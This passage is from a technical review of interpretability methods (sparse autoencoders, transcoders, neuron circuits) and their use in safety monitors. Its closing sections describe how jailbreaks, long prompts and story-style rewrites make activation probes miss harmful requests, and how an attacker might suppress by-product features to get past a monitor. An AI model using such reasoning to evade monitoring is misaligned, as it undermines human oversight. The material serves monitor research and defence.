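A behaviour this rare can still be worth catching, because a service that generates a billion tokens a day would produce it about 100 times a day. The reconstruction may carry some information about the behaviour, since several latents can identify a concept together. In Templeton and colleagues' example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. But a monitor that reads one latent at a time would miss the combination, and failing to find a dangerous behaviour among the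 dictionary's labels is not evidence that the model has no representation of it.

Changing the training text helps more than using a larger dictionary. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on 195,000 clinical questions and answers, and got better reconstruction and more interpretable latents than with SAEs trained on broad text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts. If the concept above occurred once in 10,000 tokens of the specialised text, its frequency would be well above the threshold for a dictionary of 65,536 latents. But someone has to know which behaviour to collect text about, which removes much of the appeal of a method that needs no labels.

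### Dense latents as artefacts

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found one latent that fired on 99.3% of tokens in an SAE for a model that reads X-rays. The latent's description was poor, with an F1 score of 0.40.

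The usual sparsity penalties allow dense latents. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing rates, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 5,000 latents that each fire on one token in 10,000. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more than the 5,000 rare ones would, the SAE will learn it.

According to Gao and colleagues, when sparsity is very loose, an SAE with k active latents can learn the k directions along which activations vary most (the principal components) and use them on nearly every token. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, many dense latents appeared from about k = 256 and especially at k = 512. At the same point, latents became noticeably harder to interpret, and ablating one no longer had a sparse effect on the output.

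That is good evidence for an artefact at k = 512, but most current dictionaries have a much lower L0. Even Gao and colleagues found dense latents with clear patterns that recurred across their GPT-2 dictionaries. The two densest always tracked position, one firing more strongly later in the context and the other earlier. They also found pairs of latents with nearly opposite decoder directions, in which the less dense latent seemed uninterpretable. They guessed that it existed only to cancel the other's errors.

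If dense latents are artefacts, training can discourage them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate r_i:

Penalty = λ Σ r_i (1 + r_i / r₀)

With r₀ = 0.1, the penalty for the latent that fires on half of all tokens is now 3λ, while the total for the 5,000 rare latents is still about 0.5λ. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, this penalty removed most dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Interpretability, weighted by how often each latent fires, stayed the same or improved. McDougall and colleagues included a similar penalty in Gemma Scope 2.

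Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was progress. The penalty might split a dense latent into several sparser ones that are just as hard to interpret, and some dense latents might be meaningful directions that nobody had interpreted yet.

### Dense latents as features

Sun and colleagues argue that many dense latents reflect something real in the model. They began with the opposite-facing pairs and gave each latent i a score:

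s_i = max over j of cos(w_i, w_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)

A score near 1 means that another latent has nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. (Two nearly identical latents would also score near 1, but none were found.) Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A simpler explanation than cancelled mistakes is that latent values can't be negative, so a variable that takes both positive and negative values needs two latents, one for each side. If the variable is rarely near zero, at least one of the pair fires on almost every token. The opposite-facing features in Bal's toy network have the same geometry.

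Next, they tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the space spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

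So something in the activations gives rise to dense latents, but the experiment can't show that the model uses it. Principal components would pass the same test, since they are also properties of the activations. A separate comparison is better evidence against the principal-component explanation. In each layer, one pair of dense latents pointing in opposite directions aligned with the first principal component (cosine similarity above 0.75), but the other dense latents lay mostly outside the top five components.

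Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B into six classes.

| Class | What the latents follow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context | Correlation |
| Context binding | A topic that changes from text to text | Steering |
| Nullspace | How uncertain the model's prediction is | Ablation, for some of them |
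| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Decoder weights |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Correlation |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variation | Geometry |

The causal evidence is strongest for the nullspace latents. They lie mainly in directions that the model's output matrix maps almost to zero, but they can still affect the output through the final normalisation, which divides the whole vector by its size. Suppose the component in these directions has length 4 and the perpendicular component has length 3, so the whole vector has length 5. Removing the first component reduces the length to 3, so normalisation makes every logit 5/3 as large as before. A gap of 3 between two logits, or odds of 20 to 1, becomes a gap of 5, or odds of 148 to 1. The model's top prediction stays the same, but its probability rises.

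Ablating one of these directions lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by much more than ablating random latents. When Sun and colleagues held the normalisation factor fixed, the effect shrank substantially, as expected under this mechanism. Ablating other nullspace latents had negligible effects.

Researchers tested the context-binding latents by steering Gemma's generated text towards one side of a pair or the other. A language model then judged which side's earlier passages the text resembled. For several pairs in the middle layers, steering reliably moved the text towards the topic that the latent had followed in that document. But the steering was twice the latent's usual strength in the document, so the model may not rely on these directions as strongly in normal use.

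The evidence for the alphabet class comes from the decoder weights, which show which tokens a latent promotes. These weights are a reasonable guide at layer 25, the model's last, because little computation remains that could change the effect. For the position and meaningful-word classes, Sun and colleagues describe only when the latents fire. The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents, and some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

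Dense latents also appear in other kinds of dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary that predicts MLP outputs across several layers. Six had plausible interpretations, such as commas or places where a sentence could end, though these were again based only on when the latents fired. None of the ten formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

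### What firing rate says about faithfulness

A firing rate describes only the encoder, and it depends on the text. The radiology SAE had a second latent, for detailed comparisons with earlier images, that fired on 86.8% of tokens. The same latent would probably fire rarely on web pages. Faithfulness depends on how later layers use the latent's direction, and they may use it heavily or not at all at any firing rate.

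Dense latents can also be less faithful individually than as a group. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, found that SAEs trained from different seeds learned the same dense space but divided it into different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found much the same for unstable latents in general. In both cases, it is better to ablate the group than single latents.

A large ablation effect may even be an artifact of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous activation values put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Dictionaries from different training runs reconstructed that direction from different sets of latents, whose components in other directions cancelled out. For example, two latents with decoder directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a value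 of 5, add up to (8, 0). Ablating the first leaves (4, −3), so the second coordinate is now −3 when it was 0 in the original activation.

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run. In four models, removing only the components that should have cancelled reproduced 88–100% of the damage. These latents need not be dense, and in Llama 3.1 8B they fire almost only on the first token. But the same problem could affect any group of latents, including dense ones, that together reconstruct a strong direction.

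### Filtering and alarms

The safety of filtering out dense latents depends on the purpose. Dropping them from a list of candidate alarms loses little. Dropping them from a reconstruction, or from an account of how the model reaches an answer, is unsafe on this evidence, because at least some of them carry signals that affect the output. Penalising them during training is harder to judge, since the signal may move into other latents or into the reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues did not test how their penalty affects steering or probing.

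Dense latents make poor alarms for rare behaviours because most of their firings are false positives. If a behaviour occurs on a share p of tokens and a latent fires on a share r, the latent's precision can't exceed p/r. For example, if a behaviour occurs on one token in 10,000 and a latent fires on 20% of tokens, at most one alarm in 2,000 (0.05%) is correct, even if the latent never misses a case.

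A threshold on the latent's strength sometimes avoids this limit. One of Gao and colleagues' dense latents fires on about 30% of tokens, but its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text and much lower elsewhere, so an alarm set at 14 would detect first tokens well. This works only if high values have a fixed meaning. In Sun and colleagues' examples, one context-binding latent follows facts about a casino in one document and healthcare in another. When the judge compared steered text with passages from other documents, it couldn't tell which side of that pair the text resembled in 71% of cases. With passages from the same document, the figure was 4%. The model may well use such a latent to track its current topic, but a monitor couldn't identify that topic by setting a threshold on the latent's value.

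## Dictionaries that replace computation, and the alternative of reading neurons

An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder approximates a step of the model's computation. From the input x of an MLP block, the transcoder computes a prediction ŷ of the block's output y. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, but training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty.

Transcoders make it easier to trace how one latent affects another. Between two SAEs, the effect of an early latent on a later one passes through the MLP's nonlinear neurons and depends on everything else in the activation. Transcoder latents replace those neurons, so one latent's direct effect on a later one is its value times the dot product of its decoder direction and the later latent's encoder row. For example, a latent with a value of 2 and a decoder direction of (1, 0) adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the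 pre-activation of a later latent whose encoder row is (0.5, 1).

But a transcoder can produce the model's output through different steps, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list through different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean agreement in the steps. A transcoder that lacks it may match the model on ordinary text and diverge from it on unusual text. This divergence is limited because each transcoder must predict the model's real values after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to match each other's memory after every operation would probably be the same algorithm.

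### A memorised input

Olah's toy model replaces each entry of its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per entry do this exactly:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each input entry is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise falls anywhere between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly these two latents per entry.

Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on p and outputs p:

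contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

The latents for the first three entries also rotated so that they no longer fired on p. This resembles absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one in some cases.

To illustrate the problem, let λ = 1 and b = 2, and let the latent for positive values of the first entry have the encoder row (1, −0.6, −0.6), with matching rows for the other two entries.

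| First three entries of input | Model's output | Active latents | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1, memorising | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1, ordinary | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2, ordinary | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The transcoder handles the repeated input p with one latent instead of three, but it fails on a similar input. The model itself treats p like any other input, so a researcher would be mistaken to take the memorising latent as evidence of how the model works.

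A transcoder invents such a latent only if its training data repeats an input and its training rewards sparsity. In Olah's experiments, the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity reward determined whether the latent appeared. Such a latent can also be correct, because language models probably do memorise some texts, and a faithful transcoder should contain latents for those texts. These correct latents look the same as invented ones.

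Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The note proves that the problem can occur in a simple case, but does not establish how common it is in language models.

### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian of a layer lists how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. Olah proposes using it to detect a wrong mechanism, because two layers can agree on an output while disagreeing about which inputs it depends on. At p, these are the slopes for the first three entries in the example above:

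| | Model | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Each of the model's three outputs depends only on its own input, but in the transcoder a single latent produces all three outputs, so each one depends on all three inputs.

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

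‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here the difference is 6, because each of the six entries off the diagonal contributes 1. Computing the full tables for a real model would take an enormous amount of compute, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results, which takes little compute because it needs only gradient calculations. If the entries of v are randomly 1 or −1, the squared difference in the example is 12 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, which averages to the correct 6.

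In the toy model, the added term removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the first three entries stayed slightly rotated. Another limit of the method is that training can produce spurious latents with large weights and very negative biases, which change the slopes while barely firing and so incur little L1 penalty. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active latents reduces the advantage of such latents.

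A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the model stores features in superposition, one feature might be spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things. Olah expects the Jacobian to show one strong effect for the active feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder that matched all ten effects would also model the interference.

### Cross-layer transcoders

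Single-layer transcoders often produce long, repetitive chains of latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with one transcoder per layer and found a seven-step path in which every latent represented Copenhagen. Successive layers seemed to amplify the same feature.

They use a cross-layer transcoder to merge such chains. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

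ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec(k→ℓ) z_k

Here z_k holds the latent values at layer k, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. For one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the graph built with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in the graph built with separate transcoders.

Merging can also hide a real interaction. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other in turn, but the cross-layer version did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer version would be unfaithful if this interaction really occurs in the model.

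### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a network whose mechanism is known because researchers set the weights by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two layers:

Layer 0: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

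Layer 1: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The sum therefore reaches 2, and i becomes 1, only when both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any latents in layer 1. Eight latents in layer 0 acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. Separate transcoders reconstructed the outputs equally well but kept the second step.

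Erasing e affects the network and the cross-layer transcoder differently. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, e, g and i are all 1. If we erase e before layer 1 runs, the sum falls to 1 and the network's i becomes 0. In the cross-layer transcoder, i stays at 1 because a layer 0 latent has already written it directly from the inputs.

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty grows with the length of the vector formed by joining a latent's decoder vectors for all layers. Suppose a latent with a value of 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4 = 2, whereas four separate latents, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 4. The penalty also applies a function that levels off at high values, which further reduces the shared latent's penalty relative to that of the separate latents. In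 a TopK design, the extra decoder vectors don't count toward the sparsity limit.

The evidence from real models is less conclusive. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in each layer. This fits the predicted shift toward early layers, but does not show that the shifted latents skip steps in the model's actual computation.

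In Gemma 2 2B, separate transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder gave different accounts of how the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The separate transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and steering against them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching latents and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The steering result supports the separate transcoders' account, but different groups trained the two kinds of dictionary, and nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

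One commenter thought the last example was weak because it might show only that one dictionary missed one feature. The researchers replied that the loss encourages such omissions and that they were working on more cases. The commenter also questioned whether the toy result matters, since a single layer can compute the same function. But the network does use two steps, and the transcoder is meant to explain how the network works.

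Another commenter wanted to see inputs, such as values other than 1 and −1, on which the transcoder and the network give different outputs. The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers liked the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still use different steps. For a safety monitor, the commenter's standard covers much of what matters if "new inputs" includes interventions and later changes to the model.

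The researchers suggest penalising the decoder vectors for each layer separately, which would remove the discount in the four-layer example. Someone who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were distributed across layers, so the discount may not be the whole explanation.

### Checking a graph against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues use their dictionaries to draw attribution graphs, which show how active latents contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. The graphs come from a replacement model, in which the cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. With their largest dictionary for an 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier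 text.

Since that is too low for studying a particular answer, they correct the replacement separately for each prompt by adding back the reconstruction error at every layer and fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected replacement reproduces the model's activations and output exactly, but only because the corrections force it to, so the match is no evidence that it uses the same mechanism as the model. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also cannot show why the model attended to particular tokens.

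Perturbations provide that evidence. In Olah's toy model, both the transcoder and the true layer output (1, 1, 1) for p. If we change the third entry to zero, the first output stays at 1 in the true layer but falls to 0.4 in the transcoder, using the illustrative weights above. Ameisen and colleagues ran three tests of this kind on their graphs:

- They ablated latents and measured the effect on the model's output. A latent's total influence in the graph predicted the effect better than its activation strength or its direct connections to the output did.
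- They ablated one latent and measured the change in a later one. The graph's prediction and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72.
- They made the same perturbation in the original and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer.

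These results support using the graphs to generate hypotheses, which is how Ameisen and colleagues describe them. A short link between two latents is more trustworthy than a long path, and each important link needs its own test in the original model.

Testing only the links in a graph can miss a step that the dictionary left out. The cross-layer transcoder for the Boolean network has no active latents in layer 1, so its graph contains nothing to perturb there. Finding the missing step requires intervening on the network's own activations between the two layers.

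### Transcoders and the model's own units

In a language model whose units are known, transcoders match those units more closely than SAEs do. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to fire on each token. These neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder to produce the output of one MLP, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

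The vectors that the true neurons add to the residual stream had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the closest transcoder decoder direction and 0.465 with the closest SAE decoder direction. The transcoder also had a lower normalised error, at 0.010 against 0.038. Reading the MLP's input therefore helps, but many units were still poorly matched at an error of only 1%, even though the transcoder had almost the same form as the MLP and could have copied it.

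In transcoders trained on ordinary models, many latents are copies of single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) calls a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7. Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for around half of all latent firings in late layers.

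They used the Jacobian to test the remaining latents. In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's slopes and the MLP's, while the other latents matched the MLP poorly. The other latents also varied more between training runs. In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in a second run, compared with about 2,200 of the roughly 24,000 others. In the dictionary of a million latents, however, roughly half of the recurring latents were not neuron features, so a latent can be stable without copying a neuron.

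In another comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLPs with their own strongest neurons. The replacement did badly without adjustment. After they trained one linear map on each MLP's reduced output, it had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but a much larger reconstruction error. Some of what transcoders reconstruct must therefore have little effect on predictions.

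Transcoders kept an advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best transcoder latent and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. On the text that activated each most strongly, the latent fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. Someone who needs a detector for a specific phrase might prefer the transcoder even if its latent is a less accurate guide to how the MLP works.

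### Circuits made of neurons

Dictionaries may learn the wrong mechanism, so one response is to study the model's neurons directly. Neurons are part of the model's computation by construction, leave no reconstruction error, and do not depend on the random seed of a separate dictionary training run. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

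Many researchers had dismissed reading neurons because individual neurons respond to mixtures of concepts, and circuits built from them seemed too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons wrongly used the entries of an MLP's output vector, each of which mixes many hidden neurons. A nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which favours keeping useful variables in individual neurons, but nothing similar favours individual output entries. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

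Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimate each neuron's effect. Their method, RelP, replaces nonlinear steps with fixed multipliers. Suppose a unit computes x · σ(x) and receives x = 2. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the output is 1.76. Multiplying the input by the ordinary slope, 1.09, attributes 2.18 to the input, more than the whole output. RelP holds σ at 0.88 and attributes 1.76 to the input, which equals the output. They use this estimate only to rank the neurons, and they run the final ablation tests on the unmodified model.

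On the subject–verb agreement task from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice between verb forms, and about 200 gave almost perfect scores for faithfulness and completeness. These circuits were as small as ones built from SAE latents, even though the SAE circuits could include whole error terms.

The same researchers then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they found 257 influential neurons, chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital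 to the state.

This is good evidence that the selected neurons have the stated effects. It is weaker evidence that the six-group diagram explains the whole answer, because the researchers left out more than 90% of the influential neurons and selected the steering strength for each group. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

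### How many jobs a neuron has

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a stronger claim for neurons. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, although their model had only one layer.

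Cammarata argues that a neuron's seemingly unrelated uses often grew out of one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. On this view, gradual generalisation, rather than superposition, explains the neuron's mix of uses.

Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the analyst includes, and warns against treating it as precise. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which could count as one broad topic or several narrower ones.

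In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what activated each neuron and what later neurons did with its output. Most neurons had a single causal role or one that far outweighed the others.

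Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, since several kinds of input can call for the same output. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

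### A smaller share but a larger number

Sparse activity doesn't necessarily make a model easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than Tigges and colleagues' 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew about twentyfold. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, which have no experts.

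| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The study also qualifies the original 92.2% figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, but they left untouched a shared expert that is active on every token. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces that to 12%, still a small share, for the same rise in loss.

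These counts don't contradict Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 100 neurons. Those only have to explain the choice between two verb forms, and every other neuron stays at its average value, which can supply whatever the test sentences have in common. inneratom-ai asked how many neurons the model needs to predict ordinary text when the others are set to zero. Together, the results suggest that people can study a narrow behaviour neuron by neuron, but couldn't read everything a large model does on a token that way.

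### Used by the model but misdescribed

A neuron can be part of the computation without being faithful in the sense that matters for a latent. The model's output may hardly depend on what the neuron adds, as with most of the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed. Even when it does, the neuron's description may be wrong.

Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One neuron adds "John" to the model's prediction both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, which covers only when it activates, doesn't mention John. Someone who relied on the description would miss the neuron's role, and someone who saw only the two kinds of text might conclude that it has no single role.

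*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes between firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role. A unit can meet one of these standards and fail another. The John neuron plays one role across two unrelated kinds of text, so a high score for causal consistency would not make its description adequate.

Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions more directly by replacing a neuron's real activations with those a language model predicted for each token from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. This test is more demanding than checking whether a description predicts firing, because it weights mistakes by their effect on the model. The descriptions did better on the easier test, distinguishing passages that activate the neuron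 from random text with 95% accuracy.

The choice of text still matters. testingthewaters (2026) replied to the Goodfire work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking for tests on jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards), gibberish and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. A 2.9% rise in average loss could hide much larger damage on such inputs.

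## Whether a safety monitor needs features the model uses

A monitor can score activations accurately even if the model's later layers ignore what it measures. The argument for requiring more than accuracy has four steps:

1. A monitor in use meets inputs unlike its training data.
2. Some of the correlations it relies on break on those inputs.
3. The variables a model computes with stay tied to what the model does.
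4. A detector should therefore rest on variables the model uses.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes probes as limited because they detect correlations rather than causal variables. In the earlier two-variable example, the latent that followed the unused variable *b* lost most of its accuracy when *b* stopped matching *a*, whereas a latent that followed *a* would have lost none.

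### Inputs unlike the training data

Monitors do meet unfamiliar inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Every test set differed from the training data. Some prompts contained a short request among up to a million tokens of code, and others spread the request over a conversation or added a known jailbreak.

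The table shows how five probes performed on long prompts. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The last row shows a variant that computes a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
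| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention over ten-token stretches | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The two linear probes learn in the same way and differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. So the learned direction could still pick out an attack in a long prompt, but averaging hid the attack's high scores. If 100 tokens of attack score 10 each and 999,900 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code alone. Taking the highest score finds the attack, but it also means that any one of the million tokens in a harmless prompt can set off a false alarm.

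This failure is mostly not a broken correlation, although it looks like one. Testing whether Gemini uses the probe's direction would neither have revealed the problem nor fixed it. Training on long prompts fixed it at 22 times the training cost, and the ten-token variant did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

Other shifts did more lasting damage. When a language model rewrote the attacks as parts of a story, the ten-token probe missed 42.5% of them, compared with 8.6% of the plain versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, also missed 8.6% of the plain attacks, but only 20.7% of the rewritten ones. The probe therefore relied on something less stable than the content of the request. The results don't show whether a direction that Gemini uses would have been more stable.

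### Which variable the monitor is after

The third step, that variables the model uses stay tied to its behaviour, is weaker than it sounds, because these variables affect the output through later computations that can change with the input. Most of the latents that Hoang and colleagues ablated pushed the output in different directions in different contexts. The monitor also has to read the variable correctly. Gemma used the first letter of "short", but the latent for words starting with S did not fire on that word.

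Another problem is that many monitors are meant to detect a fact about the request rather than something the model does. In the discussion of a Google DeepMind post on SAEs, one commenter imagined that a model represents "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as a benchmark defines it. Suppose that 10% of requests are harmful by the benchmark's definition, and that the model's own concept agrees with the benchmark on 98% of harmful requests and 98% of harmless ones. A monitor that read the model's concept perfectly would have a recall of 0.98 but a precision of only 0.84. These figures are the same as in the two-variable example, but here the causal variable gives the false alarms. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels could use other information in the activation to avoid some of these false alarms.

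However, the model's own concept is better for predicting whether the model will refuse. The commenter therefore thought that predicting the model's future behaviour would be a fairer test of SAEs than matching a benchmark's labels.

On jailbroken prompts, a feature can be useful to a safety monitor even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a jailbreak leaves the model's representation of harm intact but stops later layers from acting on it. Ablating that representation on jailbroken prompts would then change nothing, so a strict test of causal use would reject it. A monitor for harmful requests should still use the representation, because these are the prompts the monitor most needs to catch.

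### The smoke alarm

The opposing view is that a monitor only has to predict unsafe behavior, so it can rely on features the model doesn't use. A smoke alarm works without detecting what started a fire because burning reliably produces smoke, whether or not the smoke helps keep the fire going.

On this view, a safety monitor needs a feature that stays correlated with the target behavior under the conditions where the monitor is used. The correlation may hold because the model uses the feature to produce the behavior, but a by-product can be just as reliable if the process that produces the behavior always produces it too.

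The argument for monitoring features the model uses is strongest when people design prompts to get past the monitor. An attacker who wants a useful answer can't suppress the variables that the answer depends on without spoiling it, but might be able to suppress a by-product without affecting the answer. The protection is incomplete, though, because the attacker may find a prompt that leads the model to the same answer through different variables.

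### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

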